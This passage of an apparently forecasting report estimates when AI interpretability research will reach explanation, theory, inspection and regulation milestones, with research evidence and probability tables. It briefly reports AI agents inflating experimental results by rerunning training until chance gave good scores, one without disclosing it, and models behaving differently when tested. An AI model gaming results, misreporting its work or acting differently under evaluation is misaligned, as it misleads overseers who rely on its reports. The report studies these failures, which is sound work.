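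Simon and colleagues conclude that neural networks are hard to explain because they are complex, not because they are opaque. They expect a theory that predicts averages over a whole network, much as physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Parts of this theory already work. With older ways of setting up a network, the best step size for training (the learning rate) shrinks as the network gets wider, so developers had to search for it again at each size. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network so that the best step size hardly changes, which lets developers find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. This saves money, but it does not help predict whether the large model will be honest.

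Access to a system's internal structure may not be enough to explain its behaviour. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a wiring map of the nervous system of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Forty years later, biologists still cannot calculate from the map what a worm will do. The map shows which neurons are connected, but not how strong most connections are or whether a signal excites or quietens the next neuron. AI researchers have both for the networks they study, which makes the worm weaker evidence that they will have the same difficulty.

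A computer chip is a closer comparison. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' standard methods to a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s chip with 3,510 transistors. They could record everything in it while it ran three video games. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only Donkey Kong from starting. Those transistors did some simple job that only this game happened to need, and were not a special part for Donkey Kong. The methods revealed real patterns but not how the chip works, which its designers had understood from the start.

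An interpretability researcher could make the same mistake with a neuron that seems to control flattery. Researchers now have better checks than Jonas and Kording used, such as replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description. Still, access only removes delays caused by poor measurement. Much of the delay in explaining lift and fracture came from not knowing what to calculate, and complete recordings would not have fixed that. Simon and colleagues are optimists who expect a theory to answer ten open questions within the next decade, but they also remind sceptics that major sciences have usually taken at least several decades to develop.

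### Which research AI can do

Unlike engines, which could not help researchers work out thermodynamics, AI can help researchers study AI. It has already cut the time needed to write proofs about software, where a proof checker rejects every mistake. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, also do well when each attempt gets a numerical score. For example, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an experiment in which agents beat a human baseline at training a small language model quickly. But when Prime Intellect, the company that ran the experiment, tested newer models without internet access, none produced a fundamentally new method.

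Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether agents could make a discovery of their own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and had to invent a new training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain. It also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when the researchers compared results after equal training time. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

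Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention its reruns. A person therefore had to check everything, which uses up some of the time the agents save. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored higher, but it had probably seen the human researchers' paper during training.

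Kirgis and colleagues set a more open-ended test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time, to answer each one. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents mostly failed through poor judgement. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Two papers make a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

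Interpretability falls somewhere between proofs and open-ended research. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on a routine part of it. The agents had to search 131,072 features of a Google model for the one that best matched a concept, such as the Portuguese language. They did this by writing their own test sentences and checking which features responded.

| Measure (higher is better) | Best agent | Feature chosen by experts |
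|---|---|---|
| Telling texts about the concept from similar texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Pushing the model's output towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

The agents were good at finding features that respond to a concept and much worse at finding ones that control it, and they often misread their own measurements. Newer agents will probably do better, because more capable agents scored higher on this test. But even the experts' features had only a moderate effect on the output.

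Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report more success with a system of agents that proposes, runs and checks its own experiments after people set the goal. In one study, the agents told a small language model that a man called James wrongly believed the World Cup final was in Los Angeles. Such models often give the true location when asked what James believes. The agents found one component that the model needed to answer correctly. Disabling it cut accuracy on these belief questions from 86 to 34 per cent but hardly affected the model's general ability to predict text. Disabling three other components cut accuracy on questions about the true location from 78 to 21 per cent.

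In another study, the agents took laboratory advice written by a model trained to be unsafe, and trained a new model only on the advice that had passed a safety filter. The new model gave unsafe answers to 48.6 per cent of test questions, compared with 18.3 per cent when an ordinary model had written the advice. These discoveries are useful, but we cannot estimate a success rate from four selected case studies, and the model with James's belief was tiny by current standards.

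Better interpretability tools for people may not suit AI agents. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, current tools for reading a model's internals do not clearly improve agents' work. Likewise, the most successful tools in AuditBench worked from outside the model.

### The arithmetic of speeding up part of a job

Suppose that reaching a milestone would take R more years at the old pace. AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before. The time needed is then:

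time = R[(1 − f) + f/s]

Engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster part speeds up a whole computer. If R is 20 years, f is 0.7 and s is 10, the time is 20 × (0.3 + 0.07), or 7.4 years. People spend 6 of those years on the 30 per cent of the work that AI does not speed up. The result depends much more on f than on s:

| Share sped up (f) | Time if AI does its share ten times as fast | Time if AI does its share instantly |
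|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.6 years | 14 years |
| 0.5 | 11 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 7.4 years | 6 years |
| 0.9 | 3.8 years | 2 years |

In the example, making AI infinitely fast would save another 1.4 years, while raising f from 0.7 to 0.9 would save 3.6. So a forecaster needs to know how much of interpretability consists of tasks a computer can score, such as writing and testing labels for neurons, and how much consists of deciding what would count as an explanation.

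No one has measured f for interpretability, but there is an estimate for AI development as a whole. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic in 2026. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and AI probably caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one. With s at 10, this implies that f is about 0.5.

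The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on the method, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also measured progress in model capabilities, which developers can score with benchmarks. Interpretability has fewer such scores, so its f is probably lower today. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and f could rise a good deal by 2035.

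### Models that change while researchers study them

The faster AI develops, the sooner researchers have to start again on a new model. Suppose a field completes one year's worth of work each year, but new models make 0.3 years' worth obsolete, so its net progress is 0.7. If AI doubles the pace of both interpretability and model development, net progress also doubles, to 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. But if models develop twice as fast and interpretability only 1.3 times as fast, net progress stays at 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7, because the extra interpretability work only offsets the extra work made obsolete.

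Models do seem to be developing that fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that progress at Anthropic is probably already more than twice as fast as the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much.

The more models have in common, the less interpretability work a new one makes obsolete. Biderman and colleagues note that most studies of circuits cover a single model, often at a single point in its training, so nobody knows whether the same circuits exist in other models or at other points in training. Sparse autoencoders can find different features in the same model when trained from different random seeds. But one study that Biderman and colleagues cite found that general mechanisms stayed the same across several model sizes and stages of training, even though individual parts could change.

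Simon and colleagues point out that image generators with quite different designs can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. If networks tend to learn the same things, an explanation of one model will carry over at least partly to the next. Simon and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how general the similarity is, and that it depends on how researchers measure it.

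Earlier technologies also changed while scientists were studying them, so the base rate already accounts for some change. Aerodynamicists faced a new drag problem with jet fighters 26 years after Prandtl's theory of wings, and engineers solved it within eight years. But aircraft fleets were usually replaced much more slowly than AI models, which can be replaced every few months.

Newer models are harder to study because they write out less of their reasoning, as Lindsey's update describes. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so a good test result may not hold in ordinary use.

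### Whether a short explanation exists

Some critics think better tools and faster research will not be enough. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a large model may be too complex for anyone to compress its behaviour into an explanation a person could follow. They pointed to years of disappointing results and recommended starting from large-scale patterns in a model's activations instead of building up from its smallest parts.

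Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, offers what is meant to be a proof. It concerns expert systems, programs of the 1980s for which programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as "if–then" rules. The argument has four steps:

1. If people could fully explain a language model, they could write readable rules that describe its behaviour on every input.
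2. Such a set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems were much weaker than language models.
4. So no set of readable rules can capture what makes language models valuable.

The third step is the weak point. Expert systems contained the rules that people managed to write by hand, so their failure does not prove that better rules were impossible. Nobody in 1980 could write a program that could beat the world chess champion, but IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997, using a great deal of computation and rules largely written by hand.

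Cheng also cites a mathematical result that is harder to dismiss, the Complexity Gap Theorem. Under this theorem, any explanation significantly simpler than a model must be wrong about some inputs. There are too few short descriptions to cover every possible model. For example, a model that answers yes or no to each of 1,000 questions could give any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of answers. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less, so almost none of those sets has a description that short.

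However, trained models are not a random sample of all possible models. They have learned regularities in language and images, which a shorter description can capture. An explanation can also be useful without covering every case. Prandtl's theory of wings fails when a wing stalls, but designers used it successfully for the angles at which aircraft normally fly. Simon and colleagues want a similarly limited theory for AI, and they compare a theory that describes everything to a map as detailed as the world, which would be useless.

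Exceptions to an explanation matter more when inspecting a model for faults than when explaining how it works. A pilot can avoid the angles at which a wing stalls, but a developer cannot keep a model away from the inputs where an explanation fails, because users choose the inputs and some of them are looking for weaknesses. Complexity is therefore only a modest reason to expect a long wait for a first explanation, but a stronger reason to doubt that interpretability will find nearly all of a model's faults.

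Cheng also argues that AI cannot avoid the problem by explaining itself, because if a larger model explains a smaller one, somebody still has to explain the larger one. That is true if people have to take the explanation on trust, but they can often test it without knowing how the larger model produced it, as Goodfire did with descriptions of neurons. Cheng accepts that partial interpretability is worth pursuing to narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

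### Estimates for 2027, 2030 and 2035

The estimates below are this report's own. They use the same formula as the base rate, starting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, with two changes.

The first change is to the pace of research from 2027 onwards. With f at 0.7 and s at 10, AI would make interpretability research 2.7 times as fast. If about a quarter of that work is lost when new models arrive, the net pace is about twice the old one. The nine years to the end of 2035 then count as 18 towards a first explanation, which makes 22 with the four years since ChatGPT. In the case studies, half of the technologies had an explanation within 22 years, the median lag, and under 2 per cent had one within four. Given no explanation in the first four years, the chance of one by the end of 2035 is therefore (0.5 − 0.017)/(1 − 0.017), or 49 per cent.

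A slow case assumes that AI's help only makes up for the changes in models, so the historical pace continues. A fast case assumes five times that pace, which requires f to be about 0.9 and researchers to lose little work to new models.

The median lag could also differ for AI, because complete access to AI systems could shorten the wait and their complexity could lengthen it. In the central estimates, these effects are assumed to cancel out, so the medians stay at 22 years for a first explanation and 32 for a predictive theory. The ranges show what happens if the true median is half or twice as long.

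The adjusted central median for reliable inspection is 49 years, which comes from dating modern medicine from aspirin. Dating it from foxglove gives the original 106. The shorter figure suits AI better because inspectors of boilers and metals waited decades for a set of specimens with known faults, and AI researchers have already made one. The range runs from 28 years, the figure for software and welded ships, to 106.

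AI does not obviously speed up lawmaking, so the historical base rate for required practice stays unchanged. Its central median is 50 years, the lag for American steamboat boilers, with a range from 32 to 70. Existing proposals are mild. For example, the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, and acknowledges that even standard measures of interpretability might be premature.

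Each cell gives the central estimate, followed in brackets by the range from changing one assumption at a time.

| Milestone | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 4% (under 1 to 14%) | 21% (5 to 54%) | 49% (19 to 84%) |
| Predictive theory | 1% (under 1 to 7%) | 11% (2 to 36%) | 32% (9 to 70%) |
| Reliable inspection by interpretability | Under 1% (up to 2%) | 4% (under 1 to 19%) | 16% (2 to 50%) |
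| Required practice | Under 1% | 1% (under 1 to 4%) | 5% (2 to 13%) |

The next table separates the two assumptions for 2035.

| Milestone | Slow to fast pace | Longest to shortest median |
|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 24 to 84% | 19 to 78% |
| Predictive theory | 13 to 70% | 9 to 64% |
| Reliable inspection by interpretability | 5 to 50% | 2 to 38% |
| Required practice | Not varied | 2 to 13% |

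The pace of research affects the 2035 forecast most for inspection. For the two kinds of theory, it has only slightly more effect than the median. The median has more effect on the 2027 forecast in every row, because even a fivefold pace adds only four extra years of work by then. The forecast for required practice depends on how quickly lawmakers act, and the history of boilers suggests that a serious accident would make them act sooner.

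The chance of inspection by 2035 ranges from 0.4 per cent if both assumptions turn out badly for it to 76 per cent if both turn out well. A forecaster who thinks there is a one in four chance that no usable explanation exists should also reduce the figures for explanation, theory and inspection by a quarter, which would lower inspection from 16 per cent to 12 per cent. The 4 per cent chance of a first explanation by 2027 will prove too low if historians later date the explanation to Cammarata's work in 2026.
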